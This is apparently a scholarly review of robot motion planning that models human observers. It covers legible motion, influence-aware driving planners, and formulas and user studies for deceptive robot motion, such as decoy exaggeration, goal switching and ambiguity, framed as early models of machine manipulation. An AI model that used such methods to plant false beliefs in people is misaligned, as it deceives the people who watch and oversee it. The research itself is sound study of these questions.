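# Legible, deceptive and influence-aware robot planning as early models of machine manipulation

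## What must a robot assume about people before it can plan around them?

Motion planning in robotics works out how a machine should move, such as the path an arm takes to a bottle or the moment a car changes lanes. Planners have typically treated people as obstacles to avoid. Between 2012 and 2018, a loose group of roboticists, many of them working with Anca Dragan at Carnegie Mellon University and then at the University of California, Berkeley, built planners that calculate what a person will believe or do in response to a movement and choose the movement partly for that effect. One planner made a robot's goal easy to read, one hid the goal, and one influenced how human drivers behaved. From 2016, some of the same researchers wrote two formal models of AI safety, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game, in which a robot serves a human whose wishes it does not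 fully know. The robot has no way to deceive the human in either model. This omission is puzzling because Dragan, who helped write both models, had already worked out the mathematics of a deceptive robot.

Dragan began this work as a doctoral student of Siddhartha Srinivasa at Carnegie Mellon. In 2012 the two published a method for a robot arm to guess what its remote operator is reaching for. Papers on legible motion, which lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, came out in 2013. Her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), extended the same formalism to deception. She then moved to Berkeley, where she worked on both planning and safety. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presented the planner that influences human drivers. The two safety models appeared the same year, in *Cooperative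 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) in June and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) in November. The same four people wrote both papers. One of them, Stuart Russell, became head of a center for such research that Berkeley opened in August (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

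### Trajectories, costs and rewards

A trajectory is the robot's configuration, the position of every joint, at each moment of a movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, write it as a curve $\xi$ from a starting configuration $S$ to a goal $G$. A cost function $C$ assigns each trajectory a number, which is lower for more efficient movements. If efficiency means a short path, then $C[\xi]$ is the path's length, and the trajectory with the lowest cost is a straight reach when nothing is in the way.

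A reward function works the same way with the sign reversed, so that higher is better, and it can score anything an agent is trying to achieve. It usually has a fixed form with some unknown numbers, called the reward parameters and written $\theta$. Suppose a driver's reward for each second on the road is $\theta_1$ times the distance covered, minus $\theta_2$ times a measure of how close the other cars are. Every driver then has the same formula, but a driver who is late for work has a large $\theta_1$ and a nervous one has a large $\theta_2$. To find out what sort of driver is in the next lane, a robot has to estimate only these two numbers.

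### A game too hard to solve

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, put several years of this work into one notation. Interaction is a game with two players, a robot $R$ and a human $H$. The state $x$ describes the world, the robot and the person. At each step the robot takes an action $u_R$, the human takes an action $u_H$, and each collects a reward:

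$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad\qquad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$$

Each player's reward depends on both players' actions, since how well a merge goes for one driver depends on what the other driver does. The two reward functions may differ, and each player might not know the other's $\theta$. Each player tries to maximize its total reward over some number of steps, written $R_R$ for the robot and $R_H$ for the human.

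Dragan gives several reasons not to predict the human by solving this game and assuming that the human has solved it too. The first is computational. Even when two players want exactly the same thing, finding their best pair of plans under hidden information is in general NEXP-complete, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note from earlier work on complexity. General-purpose algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

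When the players want different things, the robot must also assume which solution to expect. The usual solutions in game theory are equilibria, pairs of plans in which neither player would gain by changing only their own, and a game of this kind has many. When two cars meet at a one-lane bridge, there is one equilibrium in which the first car waits and another in which the second does. A robot driving one of the cars can compute both and still not know which one the other driver expects.

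Dragan's remaining objection is that people do not make everyday decisions by solving games, and faster computers would not address it. I think this objection matters most for the work that followed.

A robot needs to predict what the person in front of it will do, but an exact solution of the game only predicts what a perfectly rational player would do.

### Simpler stand-ins for the human player

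The crudest assumption is that the person is a perfect collaborator with the same reward function as the robot. The robot computes the best joint plan and carries out its own share. People depart from such a plan almost at once because they want something slightly different, do not know what the robot is optimizing, or plan imperfectly. Replanning solves much of this problem. In an online experiment that Dragan describes, 234 participants worked with a robot avatar on travelling-salesman puzzles, in which the team had to reach a set of targets in the least time. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each target the person reached than when it kept to its original plan, and they did better still when it predicted the person's next target and replanned in advance. Robots still replan this way. For example, the planner in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning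 in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) revises its beliefs about the human after each observation and replans over a moving window of time.

A more realistic model assumes that a human collaborator looks only one step ahead. Someone who takes a mug from a robot tends to grasp it in whatever way is comfortable, and may then have to twist an arm or change grip to set it on a shelf. A robot that expects this can hold the mug so that the comfortable grasp also works well at the shelf. The person still chooses the grasp freely, but the robot has influenced which grasp is comfortable. This is a mild case of influence-aware planning, in which a robot predicts how people will react to its actions and chooses actions partly to bring about those reactions.

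Other drivers are not collaborators. For them Sadigh and colleagues used a best response, the action that is best for one agent when the other agent's action stays fixed. In Dragan's notation, with $x^0$ for the starting state and bold letters for whole sequences of actions, the human's response to a robot plan is

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

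and the robot picks the plan whose predicted response suits it best:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R))$$

Suppose a driver loses 1 point for braking and 100 for a collision. If the robot car merges in front of her, her best response is to brake, so the robot merges, expecting her to do so. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game, in which the robot moves first and the driver responds. This setup largely avoids the problem of equilibria, because only the robot is planning around the other player.

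This model makes two strong assumptions, that the human never tries to influence the robot and that she responds to the robot's actual plan as though she could see it. A driver who knows the plan cannot hold a false belief about it, so the model cannot represent deception, even though its whole purpose is to let the robot influence people.

### Inferring what a person wants

So far the robot has known the human's reward parameters. When it does not, it can treat her behaviour as evidence about them, provided it can say how probable each action would be under each possible $\theta_H$. A model of perfect rationality serves badly here, since a single slip would rule out the true answer. Roboticists therefore use a noisily rational model, in which people choose better options more often and the probability of an option rises exponentially with its reward:

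$$P(\text{option}) \propto \exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. In the version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for the off-switch game, $\beta = 0$ gives a perfectly rational human, and a very large $\beta$ gives one whose choices don't depend on the reward.

Suppose a corridor forks. A café is 4 minutes away by the left branch and 5 by the right, while a library is 5 minutes away by the left and 4 by the right. If the reward is minus the walking time in minutes and $\beta = 1$, a person going to the café takes the left branch with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-5})$, or about 73%. The probability rises to 98% with $\beta = 0.25$ and falls to 56% with $\beta = 4$.

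A known weakness of the formula is that it comes from econometrics, where people choose among separate options, whereas movements form a continuum, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robot Models of Human Behavior*. If we paint a line down the left branch and count its two lanes as two routes, the predicted share of café-goers who turn left rises from 73% to 84%, although the walk is the same. Their alternative accounts for how similar trajectories are, instead of treating each one as a separate option.

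Bayes' rule runs the model in reverse. The robot starts with a belief $b(\theta_H)$, a probability for each possible value, and after seeing the person act it multiplies each probability by how well that value predicted the action:

$$b'(\theta_H) \propto b(\theta_H)\, P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta_H)$$

In the corridor, $\theta_H$ is the destination. If the robot starts out considering the café and the library equally likely, a left turn raises the café's probability to 73%, and a second left turn, at a fork with the same walking times, raises it to 88%. If the café starts at 20%, the first left turn raises it to 40%, so the library is still more likely.

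Cognitive scientists had proposed the same calculation as an account of how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked participants to watch animated agents move through simple mazes. Their model slightly penalized each step an agent took before reaching its goal, assumed that the agent chose good steps with some noise, and worked backwards from the agent's movements to infer the goal. Across three experiments, participants judged an agent's goal during the movement, judged it in retrospect, or predicted what the agent would do next. The results supported the idea that people make approximately rational inferences of this kind. How well the model explained an action depended on which kinds of goals it allowed. A woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back looks erratic if the model allows her only one fixed destination,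 but her path makes sense if it also allows that she changed her goal or had just posted a letter on the way to somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues also assumed that their agents could see the whole maze, so the model attributes goals to the agents but never mistaken beliefs, a simplification that matters for deception.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to a whole reward function. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem as using measurements of an actor's behaviour over time to find the reward function it is optimizing. The same behaviour can fit several reward functions equally well. For example, a person who walks straight to the café may like the coffee, the warmth or the company. Some early methods picked one candidate by a rule of thumb, while Bayesian methods keep a probability for each. As Dragan notes, the belief update above is Bayesian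 inverse reinforcement learning when the robot has watched a complete trajectory. A robot that must react halfway through has to add up the probabilities of all the ways the movement might continue.

### Changing actions and changing beliefs

People make such inferences about robots too, and the psychology behind that idea came from research on infants. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the new, straight route, which suggests that the pointless jump surprised them. Csibra and Gergely explain this by the principle of rational action, under which an observer explains an action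 by a goal only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) states the principle in terms of the most efficient means available, and a cost function can measure efficiency.

An observer model is a robot's mathematical model of how a person watching it infers its goal from its movement. Dragan and Srinivasa's version assumes that the person expects low-cost trajectories, regards costlier ones as exponentially less likely, and applies Bayes' rule to the possible goals. The mathematics is the same as in the corridor example, but here the person holds a belief about $\theta_R$ and updates it from the robot's movements.

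With such a model, a robot can plan to change what a person believes, which differs from planning to change what she does. When the robot car merges, the driver brakes because a car is in her way, and the equations don't include her beliefs. Sadigh and colleagues say their car's behaviours arise "without ever explicitly modeling communication". A robot arm that swings wide of one bottle on its way to another obstructs nobody, and its extra movement has an effect only through what the observer concludes from it. Csibra and Gergely made a similar distinction in child development. A child who explains actions by goals and physical facts alone can alter someone's action only by physical means, such as blocking the way. A child who attributes beliefs and desires can also influence those, and their examples are informing, promising and pleading.

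Whether a planner represents people's beliefs is clearer from its equations than from what happens on the road. A driver who sees a robot car back away from an intersection probably concludes that it is letting her through, and goes for that reason, even if the planner doesn't represent her conclusion. A planner that does represent it can search for a movement that produces a chosen belief. Dragan and Srinivasa, whose work on legible motion aimed to produce true beliefs, described this step as reaching the point of "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this".

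## How can a robot's movement show what it is about to do?

A robot arm is reaching for one of two bottles that stand close together on a table, and a person sitting opposite wants the other. If the arm heads straight for the right-hand bottle, its movement at first looks almost the same as a reach for the left-hand one, so she has to wait. If it swings out to the right first, she can tell much sooner which bottle it is reaching for. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined these two ways of moving separately and predicted that they could conflict.

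A robot's motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know its goal can infer the goal quickly and confidently from its trajectory. Its motion is predictable if it follows the trajectory that an observer who already knows the goal would expect. For a goal $G$ and a trajectory $\xi$, the most legible motion maximizes $P(G \mid \xi)$, and the most predictable motion maximizes $P(\xi \mid G)$.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) note in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that, by Bayes' rule, an efficient movement toward the true goal is also a clear one when it would make no sense for any other goal. If the bottles stand at opposite ends of a long table, the direct reach is also the clearest. Efficiency and clarity conflict when the bottles are close together, because the same efficient beginning would suit both.

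### From part of a movement to a belief about the goal

The observer model gives a probability for a complete trajectory, based on its cost $C$, but an observer who is still watching has seen only the part from the start $S$ to the robot's current position $Q$. To find how probable that part is for a given goal, we add up the probabilities of all the complete trajectories to $G$ that begin this way, and divide by the total for all trajectories from $S$ to $G$:

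$$P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)=\frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]}\int e^{-C[\xi_{Q\to G}]}}{\int e^{-C[\xi_{S\to G}]}}$$

The integrals run over every possible trajectory between two points, which makes them hard to compute. Dragan and her co-authors therefore approximate each one using only the best trajectory. If $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, then

$$P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\approx\frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}$$

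The top line contains the cost so far plus the cheapest way to finish, and the bottom line contains the cheapest way to make the whole trip. The more the robot has already wasted if it is going to $G$, the lower the probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies by the prior $P(G)$, the probability that the observer gave each goal before the robot moved. The cost so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels:

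$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\propto e^{\,V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}\,P(G)$$

When cost is path length, the exponent is how much closer the robot has come to $G$. The belief therefore depends on where the robot is now, not on the route it took.

Suppose a hand starts at $(0,0)$, the wrong goal $A$ is at $(-1,4)$, the true goal $B$ is at $(1,4)$, and the observer considers them equally likely. Both goals are 4.12 units away. A quarter of the way along the straight path, at $(0.25,1)$, the hand is 3.09 from $B$ and 3.25 from $A$. It has come 0.16 units closer to $B$ than to $A$, so

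$$P(B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.16}}\approx 0.54$$

which is hardly better than a coin toss. If the hand goes to $(1,1)$ instead, it is 3 units from $B$ and 3.61 from $A$, and $P(B)$ is about 0.65. Continuing straight up from there to $B$ gives a path about 7% longer than the direct one. The table follows both paths to the end.

| Height of the hand | $P(B)$, straight path | $P(B)$, path through $(1,1)$ |
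|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 4 (at $B$) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Both columns end at the same number because both paths end at the same place. The extra movement makes the observer more confident early on, when she can still use the information. She still gives $A$ a 12% chance at the end because a noisy mover heading for $A$ could have wandered to $B$ first.

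### Planning for an early, correct guess

The legibility score turns this into a single number for a whole trajectory. It averages the probability of the robot's actual goal $G_R$ over the movement, with a weight $f(t)$ that is larger at earlier times:

$$\text{Legibility}[\xi]=\frac{\int P(G_R\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

A simple choice is $f(t)=T-t$, the time remaining in a movement that lasts $T$. If the hand in the example rises steadily and we take only the values at heights 1, 2 and 3, the weights are in the ratio 3:2:1. The straight path then scores about 0.59 and the detour about 0.68.

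This score can compare two given movements. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), built a planner that searches for a movement with a high score. It starts from the most predictable trajectory, then repeatedly calculates how a small shift at each point would change the score and moves the whole trajectory a little in the direction that raises the score.

They found that the search may never stop. With two goals and a cost that adds up squared velocities, pushing the trajectory further from the wrong goal always raises the score. The same thing happens in the example with path length. If the hand goes out to $(5,1)$ before turning back to $B$, $P(B)$ has risen to 0.85 when it reaches $(5,1)$, but the whole path is about two and a half times the direct distance. A real person watching this would probably wonder whether the robot was malfunctioning.

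Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to limit the trajectory's cost, $C[\xi]\le C_{\max}$. They call the region within this limit a trust region because they trust the observer model only there. When the planner reaches the limit, its updates follow the gradient of $\text{Legibility}-\lambda C$ instead of legibility alone, so $\lambda$ penalizes straying too far from what the observer expects. The limit keeps the planner away from movements that the model describes badly, but it does not make the model more accurate for those movements.

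A robot needs to exaggerate more when the goals are closer together or nearer to the robot. If we double every distance in the example, $P(B)$ at the turning point rises from 0.65 to 0.77, because the wasted movement doubles. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the predictable path, since leaning to either side would suggest a neighbour. When the cost function includes keeping clear of an obstacle, the planner may move the arm closer to the obstacle than people expect, because this makes the two goals easier to tell apart. This is a drawback for a robot working near people.

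### What observers inferred

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the two definitions on three characters: a moving dot, a human actor and HERB, a two-armed robot at Carnegie Mellon. To measure legibility, they asked people to stop a video as soon as they felt confident about the goal. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and incorrect answers scored zero. Legible trajectories averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73 ($p = .019$), which supports the main claim, although the difference is modest.

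The experiment's test of predictability succeeded only for the dot, which people expected to take the direct path. They did not expect the trajectory that the researchers had planned as predictable for HERB, and in a follow-up, five subjects each expected a different path. A dot has one obvious way to be efficient, but an arm with many joints could keep the hand's path short, turn its joints as little as possible or move the way a human arm would. The observer model has to reflect whichever of these people expect.

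Despite this failure, HERB's legible motion was still easier to read. This may be because legibility depends on comparing goals. A cost function can be wrong about the exact path people expect and still correctly assign a high cost to swinging right to reach a bottle on the left. In discussing computation, Dragan and Srinivasa similarly say that a poor approximation of the cost may have little effect on legibility.

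Nobody has a general way to find the cost function that matches what people expect of a robot's movement. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, still define legibility by the 2013 score, but they note that people's expectations are rarely available as an explicit cost. They propose collecting movements that people demonstrate or endorse for a known goal, fitting a probability distribution to them, and adjusting it by how often people interrupt the robot. The result depends on who demonstrated or endorsed the movements. Dragan and Srinivasa raised the opposite possibility of training people to expect a particular robot's way of moving.

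Dragan and Srinivasa tested the trust region separately with another 320 people recruited online, 297 of whom gave usable answers. Each person watched one of seven videos of a moving dot. In one video the dot took the predictable path, and in the other six it followed legible paths with cost limits that doubled from 10 to 320. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. Legibility scores peaked at a limit of 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had expected them to fall.

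The individual answers suggested why. With the limit at 320, people either guessed at the very start or waited until the end, so the score showed little about the middle of the movement. A follow-up therefore showed 90 people only the first half of a movement and asked them to guess the goal. Confidence and accuracy were higher at a limit of 40 than at either extreme. People who saw the most exaggerated path also believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The observer model cannot represent this belief, because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list.

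Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa write that legible motion "manipulates" the observer's expectation. The robot departs from the movement she would expect because of what she will conclude from the change. The purpose is to inform her, and if the planner works, she ends up with a true belief about the robot's goal. However, the formula works for any candidate goal, so a planner could also use it to suggest a goal the robot does not have.

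### When the observer sees less, or sees too much

The original score assumes that the observer knows the robot's exact position at every moment. But a person sitting beside a robot may barely be able to see it swing to the right. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) projects the trajectory and the goals onto the observer's two-dimensional view and calculates the cost there. For a viewer at the side, the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner exaggerates the motion upward.

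Objects can also hide part of the movement. While the robot is out of sight, changing its path can't change what the observer believes, so the planner keeps the path fairly straight there and exaggerates it where the observer can see. In a test with 94 usable responses, a dot passed behind a screen with a small window in it. The planner that accounted for the screen took the dot past the window, while the original planner missed it, and the path that passed the window was significantly more legible ($p = .010$). Once the dot had reappeared, people's guesses and confidence were nearly identical for the two paths. The formula predicts this if belief depends on the dot's present position and not on its route.

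The results for a simulated robot arm were less encouraging. Planning for the viewer's angle raised the share of correct guesses from 20% to 44%. But the scenes Nikolaidis and colleagues illustrate contain two bottles, and if viewers had only those two to choose from, random guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers conclude that from some angles arm movement alone may not be enough, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

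Clutter makes a robot's target harder to guess, even when people have a good view. In *Through the Clutter* (2024), Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach for objects, pausing each movement so the viewers could rank their guesses. One setup had five objects in a row, and the other had 20 close together. The study compared a later legible planner by Bodden and colleagues with a new one that steers the hand away from every object except its target. Both did well with five objects and significantly worse with 20. The new planner did better than the older one only in the cluttered setup, so a test with five objects alone would not have shown its advantage.

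Neither planner was Dragan and Srinivasa's, but their middle-goal example suggests that their method would also perform poorly on a crowded table, where most objects have neighbours on several sides and a motion that leans away from one leans toward another.

### Does a legible robot help people act?

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested legible motion in a less artificial task than watching a video and naming the robot's goal. People worked physically alongside a robot and had to act on their guess about its goal. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than motion planned without the observer in mind. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends the approach from arm movements to sequences of actions produced by standard planning software. For example, a kitchen robot making tea might be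 able to fetch either the cup or the teapot first. Starting with the teapot shows people earlier that it is making tea and not coffee.

People sometimes need to know how a robot will move rather than where it is going. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor, putting stickers on easels, while a wheeled robot came the other way. One controller used the 2013 approach to make the robot's destination legible. But the destination in a corridor is obvious, and the direct route is already the legible one. The walkers needed to know which side the robot would pass on. They rated this robot's competence at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, against 5.05 for a controller with no legibility term, a difference that was not significant. Two controllers that signalled a passing side and adapted it to the walker scored 5.66 and 5.75, and people moved more smoothly with them than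 with the destination-based robot.

This result doesn't rule out the inference formula, since one of the better controllers still used it, with a passing side in place of a destination. But the direct evidence that people understood these robots better is weaker. When the researchers asked walkers whether they could quickly tell where the robot was trying to go, the answers did not differ significantly between controllers.

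Goyal and colleagues also model inattention by dividing every cost by a number $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 4 in the earlier example, the detour through $(1,1)$ raises $P(B)$ only to 0.54, the value an attentive observer gets from the straight path. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this benefit.

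Legibility should also help people supervise a robot, since they can stop a mistake sooner if they see it coming. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people. A robot arm placed coloured shapes into holes, and participants could push it toward the right hole whenever they thought it was about to go wrong. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for some participants and 25% for others. Its movements were predictable, legible or deliberately misleading at the start.

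The researchers found no evidence that legible motion brought earlier corrections or better judgments about when to correct. The robot's competence mattered much more. People failed to correct about 11% of the weaker robot's mistakes but only 3% of the stronger one's, perhaps because they held the stronger robot to a higher standard. With only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of legibility. Half of the robot's planned failures also ended away from every hole, and an observer trying to guess which hole the arm is heading for will find such a movement hard to read however clearly the arm moves.

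People who pushed harder generally placed the shape more precisely, and learning systems often rely on this relationship to interpret a push. With the weaker robot, however, force and precision were significantly less closely related for legible motion than for predictable motion ($p = .0075$). A robot that learns from corrections may therefore need to account for how its own movements affected the person correcting it.

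Legible movement has a clearer benefit when the robot is helping someone reach her own goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms for people with motor impairments, where the user steers with a joystick and the robot guesses which object she wants. If the robot guesses correctly but moves ambiguously, she keeps steering unnecessarily, and if it guesses wrongly, she finds out late. Their robot therefore favours actions that a user who wanted the guessed object would be much more likely to take than a user who wanted the object most easily confused with it. In tests with 20 people in a simulation and 15 using a physical arm, participants understood the robot's guesses significantly better and put significantly less effort into steering than they did with standard assistance.

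### Planners with adjustable legibility

Recent planners often use diffusion models, which learn from example trajectories how to turn random noise into a new trajectory step by step. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) use one in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. Their system draws an ellipse between the robot and its goal. If another goal falls inside, the system exaggerates the robot's movement to make it legible. Otherwise, it produces an efficient movement.

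The researchers tested their planner in simulation, using a score that rewards distance from the wrong goal when the goals are close together, and short paths when they are far apart. In a navigation task with well-separated goals, it scored 0.76, against 0.32 for an earlier diffusion planner that always exaggerates. With close goals, the older planner scored slightly higher, 0.62 against 0.59. The new planner also ran on a real arm, but the researchers have not yet tested it with observers. The score measures geometry, which the experiments with HERB and the exaggerated dot show can be a poor guide to what people infer.

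In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), Shi, Grislain and colleagues made legibility a continuous setting. They generated varied curved paths, ranked them by how early each one indicated the true goal, and trained a diffusion model to produce a path of any requested rank. A setting of 1 gives the most legible motion, 0 gives predictable motion and −1 gives the most ambiguous motion, which they suggest a robot could use against an adversary. In simulated reaching tasks, the paths changed smoothly with the setting, but no human observers took part.

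## How can a robot's movement mislead, and are people fooled?

Roboticists built a deceptive robot before anyone used the mathematics of legible motion to deceive. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) had one small wheeled robot hide from another in one of three places, with coloured markers standing along the routes. The hider drove toward one place, knocking over the markers that a robot going there would usually hit, then changed course and hid in another. The seeker chose one place to search based on which markers had fallen.

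The hider used a table of what each robot would gain from each pair of actions to decide whether to deceive the seeker. It did so only if the robots' interests conflicted and its own result depended heavily on what the seeker did.

The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials. This is weak evidence by itself, because a seeker searching at random would miss it in about 13. But the seeker went to the wrong place in all 13 trials where the hider knocked over the right markers. In the other 7, the hider knocked over the wrong ones. In a simulated version, where the hider could also leave false heat or sound signals, its success rate was 78% when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors and 95% when it knew all of them. Wagner and Arkin conclude that a deceiver needs a model of whoever it is trying to deceive.

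The US Office of Naval Research funded this work. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Researchers give robots the capability for deceptive behavior* (2010), suggested that battlefield robots could mislead an enemy and that a rescue robot might need to deceive a panicking victim to calm her. But in the experiment, the hiding robot fooled only another robot and picked its false signal from a short list.

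### Planning a false impression

In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) let a robot search through whole movements for one that would mislead a person. They call a motion deceptive if it leads an observer to believe the robot isn't heading for its actual goal. A longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), also examined what happens when a robot deceives the same person repeatedly.

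The observer model is the one from the work on legible motion, in which a person judges each goal by how much closer the robot has come to it. A legible robot maximizes the probability of its actual goal $G_R$ along the way. A deceptive robot minimizes it:

$$\min_{\xi}\int P(G_R\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

This score has no extra weight on the early part of the movement, so a moment of false belief counts equally whenever it occurs.

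To exaggerate, the robot picks a decoy goal $G_D$ and makes that goal look as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\xi}\int P(G_D\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

With only two goals, maximizing the probability of the decoy is the same as minimizing the probability of the true goal. With more goals, the robot must also choose a decoy, and Dragan and colleagues had no quick way to find the best one.

A robot can also switch between goals. The planner then uses a schedule $\sigma(t)$ that specifies which goal the motion should suggest at each moment, and maximizes the probability of that goal:

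$$\max_{\xi}\int P(\sigma(t)\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

In their version, the motion suggests the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement and the true goal in the rest. Finally, the robot can stay ambiguous by keeping the two probabilities as close together as possible:

$$\min_{\xi}\int \left|P(G_R\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})-P(G_D\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\right|dt$$

In the earlier example, a hand starts at $(0,0)$, the true goal $B$ is at $(1,4)$ and the wrong goal $A$ is at $(-1,4)$. If the hand first moves to $(-1,1)$, it is 3 units from $A$ and 3.61 from $B$, so $P(B)$ falls to about 0.35. Crossing back to $B$ makes the whole path about 22% longer than the direct one, whereas the legible detour through $(1,1)$ added only 7%. To keep its goal ambiguous, the hand could go straight to $(0,3)$ before turning toward $B$, which also adds about 7%.

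| Height of the hand | $P(B)$, straight path | $P(B)$, decoy path through $(-1,1)$ | $P(B)$, ambiguous path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 4 (at $B$) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The deceptive reach for $B$ begins exactly as a legible reach for $A$ would, so the deception works only if the observer assumes the movement shows the robot's real goal.

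### How people would do it

In the first of seven studies, Dragan and colleagues examined how people would make a robot deceive. Six participants and a professional animator drew paths for a dot on a screen in 11 scenes, most with two possible goals. When the researchers asked for an ordinary path, everyone drew a straight line, as the observer model assumes.

In the two-goal scenes, participants' deceptive paths exaggerated toward the wrong goal in 67% of cases, switched between the goals in 14%, went plainly to the wrong goal first in 7%, and stayed ambiguous in about 5%. Under the model, an exaggerated path can make the observer confident in the wrong goal, while an ambiguous one leaves her unsure, which may explain why participants preferred exaggeration.

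People also used tricks that the planner could not. Many of the exaggerated paths circled the wrong goal, which some participants called hovering, before moving on to the right one. The animator moved the dot sideways until it was in line with the decoy, then sent it toward the decoy and turned it away at the last moment. Some participants wanted the dot to dart to its real goal at the end, while others thought slow movement would make it look undecided. The planner's objective concerns the shape of the path and does not use timing this way. The method Dragan and colleagues used to solve it also favours smooth curves over the sudden turns the animator used.

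In the fifth study, another six people reached for real objects while a motion-capture system recorded their arms. Three of them exaggerated toward the wrong object and changed direction just before reaching it, much as the planner would. One lined up a hand with the wrong object first, and another misled mostly with the torso. The sixth moved toward the wrong object in an ordinary way, and pointed out that in a game an exaggerated movement would make an opponent suspicious. The observer model cannot represent this suspicion, because it assumes the robot is simply trying to reach a goal.

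### Do viewers believe the movement?

The second study compared the planner's path with the animator's path, one participant's hovering path, and a straight line. Online, 234 people each watched part of one video, guessed the dot's goal and rated their confidence. All the deceptive paths fooled people significantly more than the straight line did ($p < .0001$).

The planner did almost as well as the animator, although the test for equivalence was only marginal ($p = .07$). The planner's smooth path revealed the goal sooner, and by the last point tested, 65% of viewers guessed correctly. At that point, the untrained participant's hovering path deceived viewers better than the animator's or the planner's, which suggests that the planner's score leaves out something that viewers use.

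A third study, with 313 usable responses, compared exaggerating, switching and staying ambiguous at six points along the path. As the model predicts, exaggeration deceived people most. Ambiguity came next and switching last, and all the differences were significant ($p < .0001$). But a surprising number of people who saw the ambiguous path were very confident that the dot was heading for one goal, when it was moving straight up the middle. The model does not predict this. A planner designed to leave people undecided may give some of them a firm false belief instead.

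The same method then planned a deceptive reach for a real robot arm with seven joints. In the fourth study, 120 people online judged either this motion or a predictable one, and the deceptive motion again produced far more wrong answers ($p < .0001$). Participants' comments resemble the reasoning in the observer model. Some thought the initial movement to the left would have been inefficient if the robot wanted the bottle on the right. When the arm began to turn back, some viewers kept their first guess and explained the turn as, for example, an adjustment to the hand's angle.

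A few people guessed correctly from the start because their idea of how the arm worked was less accurate than the one the planner was designed for. One thought the arm had moved forward so that it could swing round to the other bottle.

### A game of stealing bottles

The sixth study looked at what people think of a robot after its movement has led them to a wrong guess. Twelve people played a game in which they had to work out which of two bottles the robot would grab and take that bottle first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the real one.

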